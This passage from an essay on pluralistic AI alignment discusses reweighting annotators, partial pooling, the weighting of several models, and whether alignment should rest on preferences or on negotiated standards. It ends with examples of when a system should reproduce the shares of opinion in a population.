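|---|---|---|---|
| 70 younger annotators | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| 30 older annotators | 24 | 6 | 0 |
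| Unweighted shares | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Reweighted shares | 55% | 20% | 25% |

Each older annotator now counts as 1.67 people and each younger one as 0.71. A's share rises by 10 percentage points. A also becomes the Condorcet winner, because a weighted majority of 55% prefers it to both B and C. A maximal lottery would therefore switch from always giving B to always giving A. In this example, the choice of population affects the result as much as the choice of voting rule.

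Reweighting reduces precision. With unequal weights, the hundred annotators provide about as much information as 84 equally weighted ones. It also relies on the older people who signed up resembling those who did not. If no one over 80 took part, reweighting cannot recover that age group's views.

More detailed groups make the correction more accurate in principle but leave fewer people in each group. Six age bands and two genders would divide the hundred annotators into twelve groups of about eight. With eight people, a share of 45% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani mention partial pooling as a remedy, which moves the estimates for small groups toward the overall average. In a simple version,

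$$\hat p_g = \frac{n_g s_g + k\,\bar p}{n_g + k},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of people in the group, $s_g$ their observed share, $\bar p$ the overall share and $k$ the strength of the adjustment. If six of eight people in a group prefer A, the overall share is 45% and $k = 20$, the estimate falls from 75% to 54%. This reduces random error, but it also makes a small group that really is different look more like everyone else.

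A developer who combines several models must also choose how to weight them. Suppose one model gives answers supporting A, another B and a third C, and each answers a third of the time. The developer then splits the model for A into two, one giving economic reasons and the other moral reasons. With equal weights, half of the answers now support A, even though the population's views haven't changed. Wu and Bodhwani warn that equal weighting always depends on how the developer divides up the views. Population weights avoid this problem because the two models for A would share its 45%.

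No weighting of annotators can represent a view that is missing from the responses they see. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* gives the example of a system that answers planning questions from several perspectives, all of which assume that accessibility is a stable property visible in a picture. Someone who knows from experience that this assumption is false can't choose an answer that reflects their view.

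Bachmann and colleagues note that the people with a stake in a system are usually not its annotators. They argue that the weight of each group should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Otherwise, developers could use technical arguments to override the public's input.

### Preferences or agreed standards

The objections so far concern whose preferences count and how a model should use them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right basis for alignment at all.

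They point out that annotators usually judge how well a response meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. These judgments differ from what the annotators want for themselves, and both differ from what they would judge to be right, all things considered. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are evidence of what they would enjoy, but whether the model should generate such stories also depends on the law and the copyright holders' interests. Preferences also change over time, and people adapt them to their circumstances, including oppressive ones.

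Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to align each system with standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good general assistant would admit that it is unsure what a user wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refuse to harm other people. Preferences then serve as evidence about these standards.

Under a contractualist approach, the people affected would negotiate the standards. Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that a rule is justified if nobody can reasonably reject it. Negotiation can produce different results from any count of preferences. Copyright holders might get a veto over copying, and the people most exposed to a harm might have more say about what counts as harmful.

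The case for negotiation is partly practical. People who disagree about politics or religion may still accept the same short list of requirements for a chatbot, whereas maximizing everyone's preferences would require a common scale for comparing those preferences. If people cannot agree, they can use separate systems, as long as each system has little effect on outsiders. Where the effects are large, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for agreement on at least minimal safety standards, and they also suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept.

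Hypothetical agreement is the weakest part of this proposal, because someone has to guess what people would accept, and their own views may shape the guess. Kazeev and Phan object that if some of the parties hold harmful values, a fair negotiation may result in approval of those values. Even with agreed standards, annotators may interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, so developers would still have to decide what to do with conflicting judgments.

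Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue their case without an experiment, but the study by Stray and colleagues offers indirect support. On each of the 20 issues, at least one response had an approval above 0.60 from both sides, although the two sides disagreed about the issue itself. When a response presented both sides instead of only the participant's own, ratings of its fairness fell by no more than 2% on average. People who disagree politically can therefore share a standard for good answers. But the participants never discussed the responses with each other, so the study does not show that deliberation would produce agreement or better standards.

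### When matching shares is the right aim

Wu and Bodhwani imagine a city that asks whether to expand its car-free streets. In their example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. Whether a system should reproduce these shares depends on its task.

The city can carry out only one plan. If it drew a plan at random according to the shares, it would have a 20% chance of choosing no expansion, although 80% of people want one. A system that recommends a plan therefore needs a rule for choosing and protection for the people most affected, such as those with limited mobility. The shares are useful evidence, but first choices alone do not show whether most people would accept the exemptions as a compromise.

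If thousands of residents ask a chatbot about the plan, it can explain all three positions to each resident and report how much support each position has. Sampling one position would give most residents less information. Sampling makes more sense when each answer has to take a side and variety across users is valuable, for example when a class of debating students asks for practice speeches. A resident who asks for the best case for one position should get that case, however much support the position has.

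If the city instead wants a model to predict survey results, the model only has to match the share of residents who hold each opinion. The developer should keep even prejudiced opinions in the distribution, because a forecast without them would be wrong. The data have to come from the city's residents, and if officials plan to use forecasts for individual districts, the developer has to check the forecasts for each district.
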